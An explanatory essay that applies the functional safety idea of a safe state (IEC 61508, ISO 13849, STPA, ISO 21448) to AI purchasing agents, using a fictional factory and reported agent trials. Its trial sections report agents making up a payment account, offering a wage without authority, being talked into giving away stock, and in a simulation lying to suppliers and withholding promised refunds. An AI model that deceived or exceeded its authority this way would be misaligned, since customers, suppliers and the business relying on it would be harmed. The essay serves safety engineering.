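# Does the functional safety notion of a safe state fit AI agents in business processes?

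## What a safe state is, and the purchasing agent used as the example

Functional safety is the engineering discipline concerned with protective systems, such as interlocks, trips and shutdown controls, that must work correctly to keep a dangerous machine or plant from hurting anyone. Its general standard is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO 13849, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the controls of machinery. Much of the discipline rests on the idea of a safe state. When something goes wrong, the protective system brings the equipment into a state where it is safe, or keeps it there. For example, a metalworking press stops when somebody opens its guard, because it can't crush a hand while it is standing still.

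Companies now also use AI agents for ordinary business tasks such as placing orders, making plans and sending payments. An operator can switch off an agent that buys parts for a factory, much as an operator can stop a press. But the orders the agent has already placed still bind the company, and the parts it has not yet ordered will not arrive. The agent's equivalent of a stopped press depends on what engineers mean by a safe state, which is broader than "off".

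### The terms, on a press and a pressure vessel

The vocabulary comes from Part 4 of the IEC standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). This second edition is still current, and a third should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

Equipment under control is IEC's term for whatever can cause the harm, which may be any "equipment, machinery, apparatus or plant" that serves manufacturing, transport, medicine or some other activity. In the press example, it is the press itself, including its motor, slide and tool. The electronics that take the press through its working cycle are the control system, which IEC treats as separate from the equipment under control. This separation matters a good deal when the control system is an AI agent.

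A hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. On the press, it is the slide coming down while the guard is open. IEC notes that whether anyone gets hurt depends on whether people are exposed to the event and whether they can still escape it. The event is hazardous even if the slide closes on an empty tool, and the protection has to deal with it in that case too.

A safety function provides the protection. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, uses the definition from IEC 61508, in which a safety function is one that should achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. On the press, a switch senses that the guard is open, a controller cuts the power to the drive, and a brake holds the slide. The safe state is the slide at rest with nothing able to move it.

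The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on health and safety, gives two examples of reaching a safe state: cutting the power to a machine's motor and opening a valve to relieve pressure. The second is more instructive here. In a vessel that holds gas, the hazardous event is that the vessel bursts. When the pressure passes a set limit, the relief valve opens, gas escapes and the pressure falls. The safe state is a pressure that the walls can bear, and the pump may keep running and the plant may keep producing while the valve is open. If the gas is toxic, though, its release is also a hazardous event, and the open valve doesn't protect against it. That event needs its own safety function, perhaps a scrubber or a flare.

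Engineers distinguish what a safety function does from how reliably it has to do it. IEC 61508 states the required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. ISO 13849, which covers machinery, instead uses five performance levels (PL), from a to e. A SIL belongs to a safety function and not to a system or component, as Fowler (2022) stresses in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, so a "SIL 2 controller" is a controller that can support safety functions up to SIL 2. A purchaser's request to a vendor for "a SIL 2 agent" therefore has no definite meaning until the hazardous event and the safety function are specified.

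### A safe state need not be a standstill

The IEC defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where EUC stands for equipment under control. It defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safe state is therefore a state of the equipment in which the remaining risk is low enough for people to accept. The definition does not mention stopping, power or rest. The press stops because that is the easiest way to reduce the risk.

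The definition also applies to the equipment, not its controller. If the electronics of a press crash, whether the press is in a safe state still depends on where the slide is and whether anything can move it. The definition therefore doesn't support the assumption, common among people who work with software, that a halted program is harmless.

In practice, engineers apply the definition to one hazardous event at a time, even though it sounds absolute, because each safety function addresses one such event. The open relief valve is a safe state with respect to bursting but may be a dangerous one with respect to poisoning. This narrower sense is the workable one for a business process, where several things can go wrong in opposite directions. A safe state of the process is then a state that prevents a named hazardous event, and a claim that a process "is in a safe state" is incomplete without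 the name of the event.

IEC attaches a note to the definition that is at least as important here as the definition itself. According to the note, the equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states on the way from a potentially hazardous condition to the final safe state. In some cases, the equipment stays safe "only so long as the EUC is continuously controlled", and that control may have to last for a short time or indefinitely.

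An aircraft in flight, for example, has no state in which the crew and the autopilot can both stop controlling it. It reaches such a state only on the ground, and someone or something must control it throughout the descent and landing. A chemical reactor that needs cooling for hours after the feed has stopped is another example. In cases like these, the protective system must keep working after it first intervenes, because the safe state is lost if control fails.

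Fowler, an independent safety engineer, relates this to two broad types of safety-related system. Control systems keep the equipment in a safe state while it carries on with its normal work. Protection systems put it into a safer state when necessary, even if that interrupts the work. The press guard is a protection system. Fowler's worked example of a control system is a pedestrian crossing on a busy road. He treats the flow of traffic as the equipment under control, and the hazard is that moving vehicles and pedestrians need to use the same stretch of road at the same time. The signals separate them in time and must never show "go" to both sides at once. When no pedestrian has asked to cross, the specified default is to keep traffic moving. Red lights for everyone would also prevent collisions, but the crossing would no longer do its job of letting traffic and pedestrians through.

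### What IEC 61508 says about fail-safe design

A safe state is a condition of a system, while "fail-safe" describes a design in which a failure leads to a safe state by itself. For example, engineers can wire the switch on a press guard so that current flows only while the guard is closed. If the wire breaks, the current stops, the controller receives the same signal as it would from an open guard, and the press stops without injuring anyone. A relief valve that can rust shut is not fail-safe against that fault, which may go unnoticed until the pressure rises and the vessel bursts.

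IEC's position on fail-safe design has shifted. In the introduction to Part 4 of the first edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), the IEC committee wrote that the standard draws on a broad range of principles but does not use the concept of fail-safe. The committee wrote that the concept may be useful where the ways of failing are well defined and the complexity is relatively low, but considered it "inappropriate because of the full range of complexity" of the systems the standard covers.

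The 2010 edition is milder. It "does not explicitly use" the concept of fail-safe and omits the sentence about complexity. IEC instead states that fail-safe and "inherently safe" principles may be applicable, and that designers may adopt them if they meet the requirements of the relevant clauses. The claim that IEC 61508 rejects fail-safe design is therefore based on the superseded edition.

The 1998 reasoning is still useful, even though IEC no longer prints it. To make a system fail-safe, its designers have to know how it can fail and make each failure end in the safe state. The list of possible failures is short for a switch and a wire but long for a large program, and it is hard to see how anyone would begin to write one for a trained model. A purchasing agent that loses its network connection fails visibly and places no more orders. It may also order 10,000 bearings when the factory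 needs 1,000. In that case nothing has broken, no signal has been lost, and the wrong order has the same form as a right one.

Fail-safe design also depends on the equipment having a safe state it can fall into unaided, so it helps little where safety requires continuous control. For example, cutting the power to an aircraft's flight controls does not make the aircraft safe. The ILO Encyclopaedia notes that even a protection system that checks itself and has a secondary switch-off in case its own parts fail is not completely fail-safe, because there is only a certain probability that it will be available when needed. This is why the standards use bands of reliability.

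### A fictional factory and its purchasing agent

A learned agent is an AI system whose behaviour comes from training and which acts through software tools, such as a language model that issues purchase orders. ISO/IEC describe functions built with machine learning as driven more by the data that shaped them than by a specification. The person who has to judge the protection therefore cannot check the agent line by line against a complete written statement of what it will do, because no such statement exists.

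Consider a manufacturer that uses such an agent to buy its parts. The manufacturer is fictional and all its figures are invented.

| | |
|---|---|
| Orders | 200 a day, 50,000 a year |
| Average value of an order | 4,000 euros |
| Event A | a binding order above 250,000 euros that nobody needs |
| Event B | an essential part left unordered, which stops the production line at a cost of 80,000 euros a day |
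| Stock of parts | enough for five working days |
| Cancellation | free of charge for 24 hours, then for 15 percent of the order's value, and not possible after dispatch |

The agent therefore works about 250 days a year and commits about 800,000 euros a day. An order at event A's threshold of 250,000 euros is more than sixty times the average order and nearly a third of a normal day's spending, so someone who looked at the day's list would probably spot it. Event B is harder to see because there is no order to look at. The agent may place its 200 sensible orders for the day but leave out a seal that costs a few euros and that the line cannot run without. A stoppage costs 80,000 euros a day, so the loss passes event A's threshold early on the fourth day.

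The equipment under control in this example is most naturally the purchasing process: the stock, the open orders, the commitments to suppliers (acts that bind the company towards others), and the production line that depends on them. The wording of IEC's definition does not quite fit, since such a process is neither machinery nor plant. However, Fowler argues that the definition does not rule out a broader reading, and names the movement of trains along a track and the flow of aircraft through a portion of airspace as possible equipment under control. ISO/IEC likewise state that the term includes systems as well as individual devices.

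This support is limited because Fowler has the transport sector in mind, where the flows consist of heavy objects that can kill people. He says the essential property of equipment under control is that it is inherently hazardous. Whether a purchasing process is hazardous in that sense depends on what counts as harm. IEC's definition covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment, and a needless bill for 250,000 euros is not clearly any of these. Applying the vocabulary to purchasing is therefore an extension by analogy, and anyone who does this should say so in the specification.

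If the process is the equipment under control, then the agent is its control system. IEC separates the two, and the safe state has to be a state of the process, whereas "the agent is off" describes only the agent. If someone switches the agent off an hour after it has placed a needless order for 300,000 euros, the order still stands, and the shutdown only prevents the agent from placing another. If the agent stays off and nobody takes over the buying, stocks run down, and once an essential part has run out, the company has event B as well.

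Each event needs its own safety function. Against event A, a check might hold back every order above 250,000 euros until a buyer has confirmed the need for it. The safe state is that no unneeded order of that size binds the company. IEC also counts it as protection when a safety-related system reduces the consequences of an event it has not prevented, so a routine that finds such orders and cancels them within the 24 hours when cancellation is free would qualify too. Against event B, a check might compare the stock of each essential part with the open orders every day and alert a buyer to any gap. The safe state is that every essential part is in stock or due to arrive in time. Because the line uses up parts each day, this state lasts only if someone or something keeps ordering, which makes it similar to the situations in IEC's note on continuous control.

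The two functions can also get in each other's way, and Fowler's account of risk reduction has a place for this. He starts from the reduction in risk that a safety function would bring if it never failed, and then makes two deductions:

actual risk reduction = greatest possible reduction − risk from wrong operation − reduction lost through failure to operate

When a protective function fails to operate, some of the original risk returns, but when it operates wrongly, it adds a new risk. This added risk is usually small on a press, where the factory loses a few minutes of production if the guard switch trips for no reason, but it can be large in purchasing. A check that holds back orders above 250,000 euros will eventually hold back one that the factory needs, such as a yearly contract for an essential casting. If the confirmation request goes to a buyer who is on holiday, the check that protects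 against event A becomes a cause of event B.

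## Deciding what counts as harm and listing what can go wrong

Whether the functional safety standards apply to a purchasing agent depends on the possible consequences of its orders. An unneeded order for steel costs money, while a wrong order for medicine can kill a patient, and the standards treat these cases very differently.

### What the scope clauses cover

Neither event in the factory example fits easily into IEC's definition of harm, which covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment. In event A, the company owes a supplier more than 250,000 euros for parts that arrive in perfect condition. In event B, the production line stands idle but undamaged. Lawyers commonly distinguish property damage from pure economic loss, and the word "damage" suits a bent shaft better than lost money, although someone could argue that money is property and losing it counts as damage.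 Both events could cost the company hundreds of thousands of euros without involving any harm in the standard's sense.

The scope clause of Part 1 looks more promising. IEC writes that the standard mainly concerns systems whose failure could affect the safety of people or the environment. It then recognises that a failure "could also have serious economic implications", and allows people to use the standard in such cases to specify electronic systems for "the protection of equipment or product". Omron's *What Systems Does IEC 61508 Cover?* reproduces this wording, and IEC keeps the provision in the draft of the third edition. Voting on the draft closed on 13 November 2026, so the provision is unlikely to change soon.

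The provision requires that the loss be serious and that the system protect equipment or product. Event A meets only the first condition, because a check on large orders protects the company's money. Event B comes closer because the production line is equipment, but a line waiting for a seal is not damaged. The answer depends on what the agent forgets to order. If it forgets lubricant and the line runs until a bearing seizes, the loss is damaged equipment, and if it forgets the refrigerant for a cold store, the loss is spoiled product. The provision therefore covers a bad purchase that leads to damaged machinery or goods, but it is hard to extend to a bad contract alone.

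A company can still use the methods of IEC 61508 for its contracts, and may well benefit from them, but it can't cite this provision to claim that its check on large orders conforms to the standard. The draft scope also excludes any single system that achieves a tolerable risk on its own and needs less reliability than SIL 1. Many checks on routine orders would probably fall below SIL 1.

ISO 13849-1 is narrower still. According to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), it applies to the safety-related parts of machinery control systems, whether electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic or mechanical. It covers only functions that have to act often or continuously. It doesn't specify which safety functions a given machine needs, and its scope has no equivalent to IEC's provision on economic losses. A purchasing agent is not part of a machine's control system, so a performance level for its order check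 would only be an analogy.

### Two definitions of risk

Companies already keep registers of financial risks, but using these directly in a functional safety analysis is difficult because "risk" means something different there. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged from an ISO/IEC technical report, gives both definitions. In functional safety, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, whereas for an organisation it is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", a definition from ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management. An effect here is any deviation from what was expected, whether positive, negative or both.

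Event A is clearly a risk under the organisational definition, because an unneeded bill for 250,000 euros upsets the company's objectives. Under the functional safety definition, however, its severity is zero unless somebody or something suffers damage.

The organisational definition also allows gains to offset losses. Suppose an agent saves a company 600,000 euros a year through better prices but places one unneeded order a year that costs 300,000. A manager may reasonably conclude that the agent is good for the business. The functional safety definition covers only harm, so the savings don't count, and engineers assess each hazardous event separately. For example, the owner of a press can't use its profits to justify leaving off the guard.

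ISO/IEC give both definitions but use only the one about harm. They say that safety functions also reduce the risk of "serious economic implications", but this directly follows a sentence about harm to people and the environment and reads as a side benefit. Applying the report's advice to purely financial losses goes beyond what it covers.

The most workable specification for the purchasing agent would probably use the organisational definition to decide what counts as a loss, and the functional safety procedure to assess what can go wrong. Each hazardous event would be assessed separately, without offsetting its harm against savings elsewhere.

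### Orders that can injure people

Some purchases do lead to harm in the standard's full sense, and somebody may die even though the agent has only sent messages. A hospital's agent might order tablets at ten times the intended strength. A railway's purchasing agent might choose the cheapest offer for a brake component and receive a counterfeit. A chemical plant's agent might leave the replacement spring for a relief valve off a maintenance order, and the valve might then fail to open when the pressure rises.

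The price of an order is no guide to this. The spring may cost twenty euros, so a check that covers only orders above 250,000 euros would miss it. The factory has to go through its parts catalogue and list every item that could hurt somebody if it were wrong, fake or missing. The list would include guard switches, crane brakes and protective gloves. For these items, the equipment under control is the press or the crane, and a purchasing mistake is one way its protection can be lost. The standards for that equipment then apply, and the factory needs no special argument about economic consequences.

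Trials of agents that run shops have so far led to wasted money and missing stock, but no reported injuries. The closest case was at a café in Stockholm, where the research company Andon Labs put an AI agent called Mona in charge in April 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. In *The barista is human*, Brooks (2026) quotes Emrah Karakaya, an economist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, who asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning.

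A person could catch a mistake in Mona's suggestion before using the oven, just as a pharmacist or a goods inspector in many workplaces can catch a mistake in an order before it is used. This reduces the risk only if that person knows what to look for and has time to check.

It may be simplest to keep dangerous items away from the agent. ISO/IEC list three steps for reducing risk, in order of priority: a design that is safe in itself, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Functional safety belongs to the second step. Removing crane brakes from the agent's catalogue belongs to the first, because no protective function has to work at the right moment. The guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* makes the same distinction with heat-resistant insulation, which contributes to safety but is not functional safety.

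### What went wrong in Project Vend

The best-documented purchasing mistakes by an agent come from Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs let a language model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic has published accounts of two phases, the later one in December 2025.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | December 2025 |
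| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Locations | San Francisco | San Francisco (two machines), New York, London |
| Agents | one shopkeeper | a shopkeeper, a "CEO" and a designer of merchandise |
| Result | lost money | few weeks with a loss by the end |

The shop in the first phase was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers for about a month. It could also search the web, keep notes and email wholesalers, although Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler and the emails never left the experiment. Its instructions were to make a profit and to avoid orders much larger than the storage space, which held about 30 of each product. No separate component enforced the limit on orders.

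Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused to order sensitive items, but it handled money badly. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, Claudius bought many metal cubes and offered them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. When one of them questioned a 25 percent discount for Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all the customers, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also passed up easy profits, such as an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15.

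On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning, it claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. It attributes many of the agent's more ordinary mistakes to poor tools and instructions.

The main change in phase two was therefore better tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius had a database of customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory that always showed what each item cost. It could collect payment before it ordered. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that a human had to be involved in every purchase.

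Anthropic also added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as the shopkeeper's manager. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. However, Cash approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused, tripled the refunds and doubled the store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite this manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time before quoting either to a customer did more good.

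Two of the mistakes in phase two had nothing to do with stock, and no limit on the value of an order would have prevented them. In the first, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash worked out terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260 in all, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. In the second, Claudius began to negotiate an hourly wage with an employee who had reported shoplifting, although it had no authority to hire anyone and its offer of $10 was well below California's minimum wage.

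Anthropic then handed the shop to *Wall Street Journal* reporters as another test. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Project Vend is better evidence of the kinds of mistake agents make than of how often they make them, because the sums were small, many of the customers were trying to trick the agent, and the models are now old. Andon Labs later tested agents much more widely. By August 2025, its tests had covered seven vending machines, six language models, more than 500 users and over 14,000 dollars in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026, the company gave its agents whole businesses. Slashdot reports that Luna, which runs a store in San Francisco, started in April with 100,000 dollars and a corporate credit card and had 60,000 dollars left by September.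 According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), Luna also "cannot stop ordering candles".

At the café in Stockholm, Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times in two weeks and had to place expensive emergency orders. PYMNTS also reports ten separate orders to one supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. On some days Mona ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that the likely cause was the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, because Mona loses track of orders that fall outside that limit. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was still selling to fewer than ten customers on most days.

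An agent called Vendo had similar trouble keeping track of orders. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked it to buy supplies for a conference. With dozens of requests coming in at once, Vendo lost several orders and marked some items as bought that nobody had bought. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

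### The hazard list for the factory

In the factory, the purchasing process takes the place of the equipment under control. The analyst should count the agent's messages to suppliers as part of that process, along with the stock, the orders and the production line, because a supplier might treat a sentence in an email as an accepted order. Claudius made a wage offer in an ordinary chat message even though it had no tool for hiring anyone.

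The analyst can then take a single order and ask what would happen if it were wrong, missing, late or repeated. Process engineers do something similar when they go through a plant pipe by pipe and ask what would happen with no flow, more flow or reverse flow.

| The order is | What happens in the factory | Result | Similar case in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | the agent orders ten times the quantity, or the wrong part | event A if the intended order was above 25,000 euros; event B if the right part is essential and runs out | 120 eggs for a café without a stove |
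| missing | the agent never orders an essential seal | event B once the stock runs out | items noted as bought that nobody had bought |
| late | the order goes out when the stock no longer covers the delivery time | event B until the part arrives | sandwiches off the menu after a missed bakery deadline |
| repeated | the agent places the same order many times | a large unneeded total, possibly without event A | ten orders to one supplier in 48 hours |

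A tenfold mistake in an average order of 4,000 euros comes to 40,000 euros, which is annoying but far below the threshold for event A. The quantity would have to be more than 62 times too large to reach it, so event A is much more likely to start from an order that was already large. Ordering the wrong part is often worse than ordering the wrong quantity, because the company pays for something useless and still lacks what it needed. The delivery note may then hide the shortage, because it shows that something arrived.

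A late order may do no damage. Suppose a part takes three working days to arrive and the agent should have ordered it when the stock still covered five. The order can be two working days late without stopping the line, but each further day of delay stops it for a day and costs 80,000 euros. If the order is six days late, the line stops for four days and the company loses 320,000 euros, which is more than the threshold of event A. The same calculation applies to a missing order, because the delay grows until someone notices and places the order.

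Event A is defined as one binding order above 250,000 euros, which excludes repeated smaller orders. An agent that places ten unneeded orders of 30,000 euros each commits the company to 300,000 euros without this counting as event A. At the average order size, 63 duplicate orders are enough to exceed 250,000 euros, and the agent normally places 200 orders a day. The analyst should add a separate hazardous event for the running total, perhaps per supplier and per day, because checking orders one at a time can't detect it.

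People may also cause any of these deviations on purpose. IEC's draft scope requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions but leaves countermeasures to security standards. Such actions are a central concern for a purchasing agent. If a salesperson writes "as agreed, please confirm the yearly volume" to a human buyer, the buyer may call to ask what was agreed, whereas Claudius once accepted an employee's unsupported claim that a whole department had voted for a particular name.

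### Harm when nothing has broken

Critics of IEC 61508 object that it approaches safety through failures. The protective system must handle events such as a sensor sticking, a relay welding shut or a program crashing. But a purchasing agent can do damage while every component works as designed. When the two agents prepared the onion contract, they made a bad decision even though the model, the network and the messaging all worked.

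Simulations provide clearer examples. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, starting with 500 dollars, and is told that only the final bank balance counts. Among the best models, GPT-6 Astra ended with about 15,500 dollars on average and Claude Opus 5 with about 11,200. But TechCrunch wrote in July 2026 that Opus 5 had "lied and colluded" its way to success, in a summary reposted by LampLighter (2026) in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*. Brooks reports that an earlier agent in the vending simulation promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Such behaviour may even count as success under instructions that measure only the final balance.

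Defenders of the standard can reply that it covers more than broken parts. IEC also recognises systematic failures, which have a definite cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, procedures or documentation. ISO/IEC point out that attention shifted to these failures when software took over safety functions. On this view, an agent that signs unlawful contracts has a systematic failure in its design.

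This works only up to a point, because a failure is a departure from what a system should do, and a learned agent has no complete specification of what it should do. Everyone agrees in hindsight that the onion contract was a mistake, but no specification ruled it out beforehand. IEC's definition also requires a deterministic link between cause and failure, which is hard to establish when the same request can produce different answers on different days.

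The objection also applies less to the protective system than to the hazard list. A check that holds back every order above 250,000 euros works the same way whether the agent is faulty, deceived or too compliant. The greater danger is that an analyst who asks how each of the agent's components could fail will list lost connections and full disks but none of the mistakes from Project Vend.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoids this by starting from control rather than components. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, which may be of anything that matters to the people concerned, including money. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. In the factory, the managers instruct the agent, the agent sends orders to suppliers, and stock reports come back. For each control action,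 the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, to carry it out, to do so too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The factory's missing, wrong and late orders closely match the first three questions, and a standing order that continues after the factory has dropped a product is an example of the fourth. Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes of each dangerous case.

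STPA explains many accidents by a controller whose picture of the process no longer matches the process. This describes Vendo's false notes and Mona's forgotten orders very well, and it doesn't require any component to break. It also suggests checking the agent's records against the warehouse and the suppliers' confirmations at regular intervals. STPA doesn't yield probabilities, though, so it can't show how reliable those checks have to be. It also depends on a complete list of control actions, which is hard to draw up for an agent that can write anything to anyone.

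ISO 21448 covers a related problem in road vehicles, where hazards arise from gaps in the intended function's specification or limits in its performance. For example, a driver-assistance system can be free of faults and still mistake a lorry for the sky. Engineers look for the conditions that turn such a weakness into a hazard, then improve the function, restrict its use or test to find conditions nobody has thought of yet.

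Vendo shows how this could apply to purchasing. Its weakness was keeping track of orders, and the triggering condition was dozens of requests at once. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that the agent is really good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. A factory could limit how many open requests the agent handles and test it at that limit.

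ISO 21448 was written for cars, however, and applies to purchasing only by analogy. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate abuse, so it would not cover the reporters who emptied the vending machine. The factory's hazard list therefore needs to include a supplier who tries to talk the agent into a larger order, even if the agent passes every test of its normal work.

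## Looking for a state in which the process can safely be left

The analyst can now look for a state of the purchasing process that prevents each event on the hazard list. A press can stand still for years without becoming dangerous, but a factory can't go long without buying parts. The analyst therefore has to ask both whether a state prevents the event and for how long, which is the state's holding time.

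### Physical systems that nobody can simply switch off

Many machines have a simple safe state because their builders design them so that removing the power stops every hazardous movement. The machine safety company Pilz considers this the right choice wherever a stop is safe. However, it warns that a hard stop can lead to further hazards, and considers it outdated to treat removing the power as the only response to a fault. For example, a crane's lifting magnet drops its load when the power fails. A backup battery can keep the magnet working while the operator lowers the load, but only for as long as its charge lasts.

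An aircraft in flight needs continuous control, but its crew still has states to fall back on for a limited time. If one of two engines fails, the aircraft can continue on the other. Aviation authorities limit how far a twin-engined airliner may fly from a suitable airport, measured in flying time on one engine, for example 180 minutes. Flight on one engine is a safe state with a time limit, and the airline has to plan the route around that limit before take-off. Circling over a crowded airport is similar, except that the time limit depends on the aircraft's fuel.

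SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary of automated driving, uses "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some risk remains, because a lorry may hit a car that has stopped in a motorway lane. The hard shoulder is safer and a depot is safer still, but the car has to keep driving to reach either, perhaps with a faulty sensor.

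Driving to a better stopping place can injure someone. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and steered the vehicle to the side of the road, dragging her about six metres.

A factory's stock of parts limits its holding time much as fuel limits an aircraft's. The factory usually has days rather than hours, but it has no equivalent of the crew's fuel gauge unless somebody compares the stock of every essential part with its daily use.

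### Five candidate states for the factory

Suppose the purchasing agent starts to behave oddly on a Monday morning but has not yet placed a bad order. Stock of the scarcest essential part will last five working days, and no more is on the way. The company has five obvious options.

| Candidate state | Event A: unneeded order above 250,000 euros | Event B: line stops for lack of a part | Holding time |
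|---|---|---|---|
| Halting the agent | prevents it at once | causes it when the stock runs out | no limit for A, five working days for B |
| Blocking new commitments | prevents it at once | causes it when the stock runs out | no limit for A, five working days for B |
| Restoring an earlier state | prevents it only if a recent change was the cause | does not prevent it | none on its own |
| Handing over to a person | prevents it if the buyer checks the need | prevents it if the buyer keeps up | as long as there are enough buyers |
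| Continuing with reduced authority | prevents it through a limit on each order | prevents it for parts within the limits | until usage changes or a necessary order exceeds the limits |

Halting the agent is the simplest option. A halted agent places no orders, so it can't cause event A. The line runs on the warehouse stock from Monday to Friday, but by the following Monday the part has run out and the line stops, which is event B. If the agent stays off for ten working days and nobody takes over the buying, the line stands idle for five of them and the company loses 400,000 euros. Halting is therefore a safe state with respect to event A, but with respect to event B it is safe for five working days at most.

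The company has less time than that to act, because a new order takes time to arrive:

time left to resume buying = days of stock − days of delivery

If the stock lasts five working days and delivery takes three, as in the earlier example of a late order, somebody has to order the part within two days. After that, the line will run for another three days, but an ordinary order will arrive too late to prevent a stoppage. If delivery takes five days, somebody has to order the part immediately. A specification should therefore state both the time until the line stops and the shorter time until a stoppage becomes unavoidable.

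Blocking new commitments leaves the agent running. It can still read stock levels and draft orders, but it can't send a supplier anything that might bind the company, so the block has to cover email as well as the ordering tool. The holding time is the same as for a halt, because no parts are coming in either case. The advantage over a halt is that a buyer can look through the drafts and release the one for the missing seal straight away.

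The drafts also accumulate. After five working days there are about 1,000 of them, worth roughly 4 million euros. Some will be based on outdated stock levels, and others may be duplicates, because the agent drafts an order again when the part has not arrived. If someone lifts the block and releases the whole queue, the suppliers receive a week's orders at once. The company therefore needs a rule for ending the block as well as one for starting it.

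When software fails, operators often restore the last version that worked. For the purchasing agent, this could mean the previous model, the previous instructions or yesterday's copy of the database. Restoring the database does not withdraw orders from the suppliers, who keep their own records. If the staff restore only the database, the 200 orders placed since the copy was made disappear from the company's records but still bind it. The agent then finds the same gaps in the stock and may order everything again, for another 800,000 euros. Restoration is best understood as a repair, and the process needs some other safe state while the staff carry it out.

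Handing over to a person can prevent both events, even when they would result from orders that no rule anticipated. But at ten minutes an order, 200 orders would take more than 33 hours of a buyer's time. A company that introduced the agent to save on buyers may have only one left, who could place 48 orders in eight hours. The other 152 would have to wait, and another 152 would join them the next day. One buyer might still keep the line running by ordering essential parts first, but only if the company has kept an up-to-date list of those parts, their suppliers and their delivery times.

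The agent can also continue with reduced authority. For example, it might buy only known parts from existing suppliers, with a limit of 20,000 euros per order and a limit on the daily total. Event A is then impossible as long as something other than the agent enforces the limits.

A stricter version replaces the agent's judgement with a fixed reorder rule. Suppose the line uses 40 seals a day, delivery takes three days, and the company wants a margin of two days. The rule is to order more whenever the total number of seals in stock and on order falls to 200. Because the total includes seals already on order, the rule avoids the duplicate orders that some agents have placed.

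Such a rule is not obviously worse than a modern agent. In *AutoVend* (2026), four of five language-model agents did worse than a rule-based method of inventory control in a simulated network of vending machines. The result may not carry over to a factory, which has many more parts than a vending machine, but it suggests that routine restocking needs little judgement. The rule fails when circumstances change. If the factory doubles its output, a stock of 200 seals drops from five days' supply to two and a half, which is less than the delivery time.

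Reduced authority is the only candidate that could prevent both events for more than a week without several extra buyers, but someone would still have to handle orders that exceed the limits. A sensible specification would probably combine several candidates. The company could block new commitments as soon as it notices trouble, because blocking takes seconds, and then switch to the reorder rule within two working days, with a buyer for the exceptions. The block would be an intermediate safe state of the kind IEC's note allows for.

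### A production plan that goes out of date

The output of some agents stays in use after they stop. Suppose the factory uses a second agent to plan production. Every evening it draws up a schedule of jobs for the next ten working days. The machine operators follow the schedule, and the purchasing agent buys parts for it. If the planning agent stops, the last schedule remains in force. The machines keep working, and nobody has an obvious reason to raise an alarm.

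The old schedule is almost right on the first day, but it becomes less accurate as customers cancel, machines break down and urgent orders come in. If 5 percent of the jobs that are still correct become wrong each day, the share that remains correct after n days is 0.95ⁿ, or 77 percent after five days and 60 percent after ten. A factory that can tolerate one wrong job in ten has a holding time of about two days. The 5 percent is invented, but a real factory could measure its own rate by comparing old schedules with what it produced.

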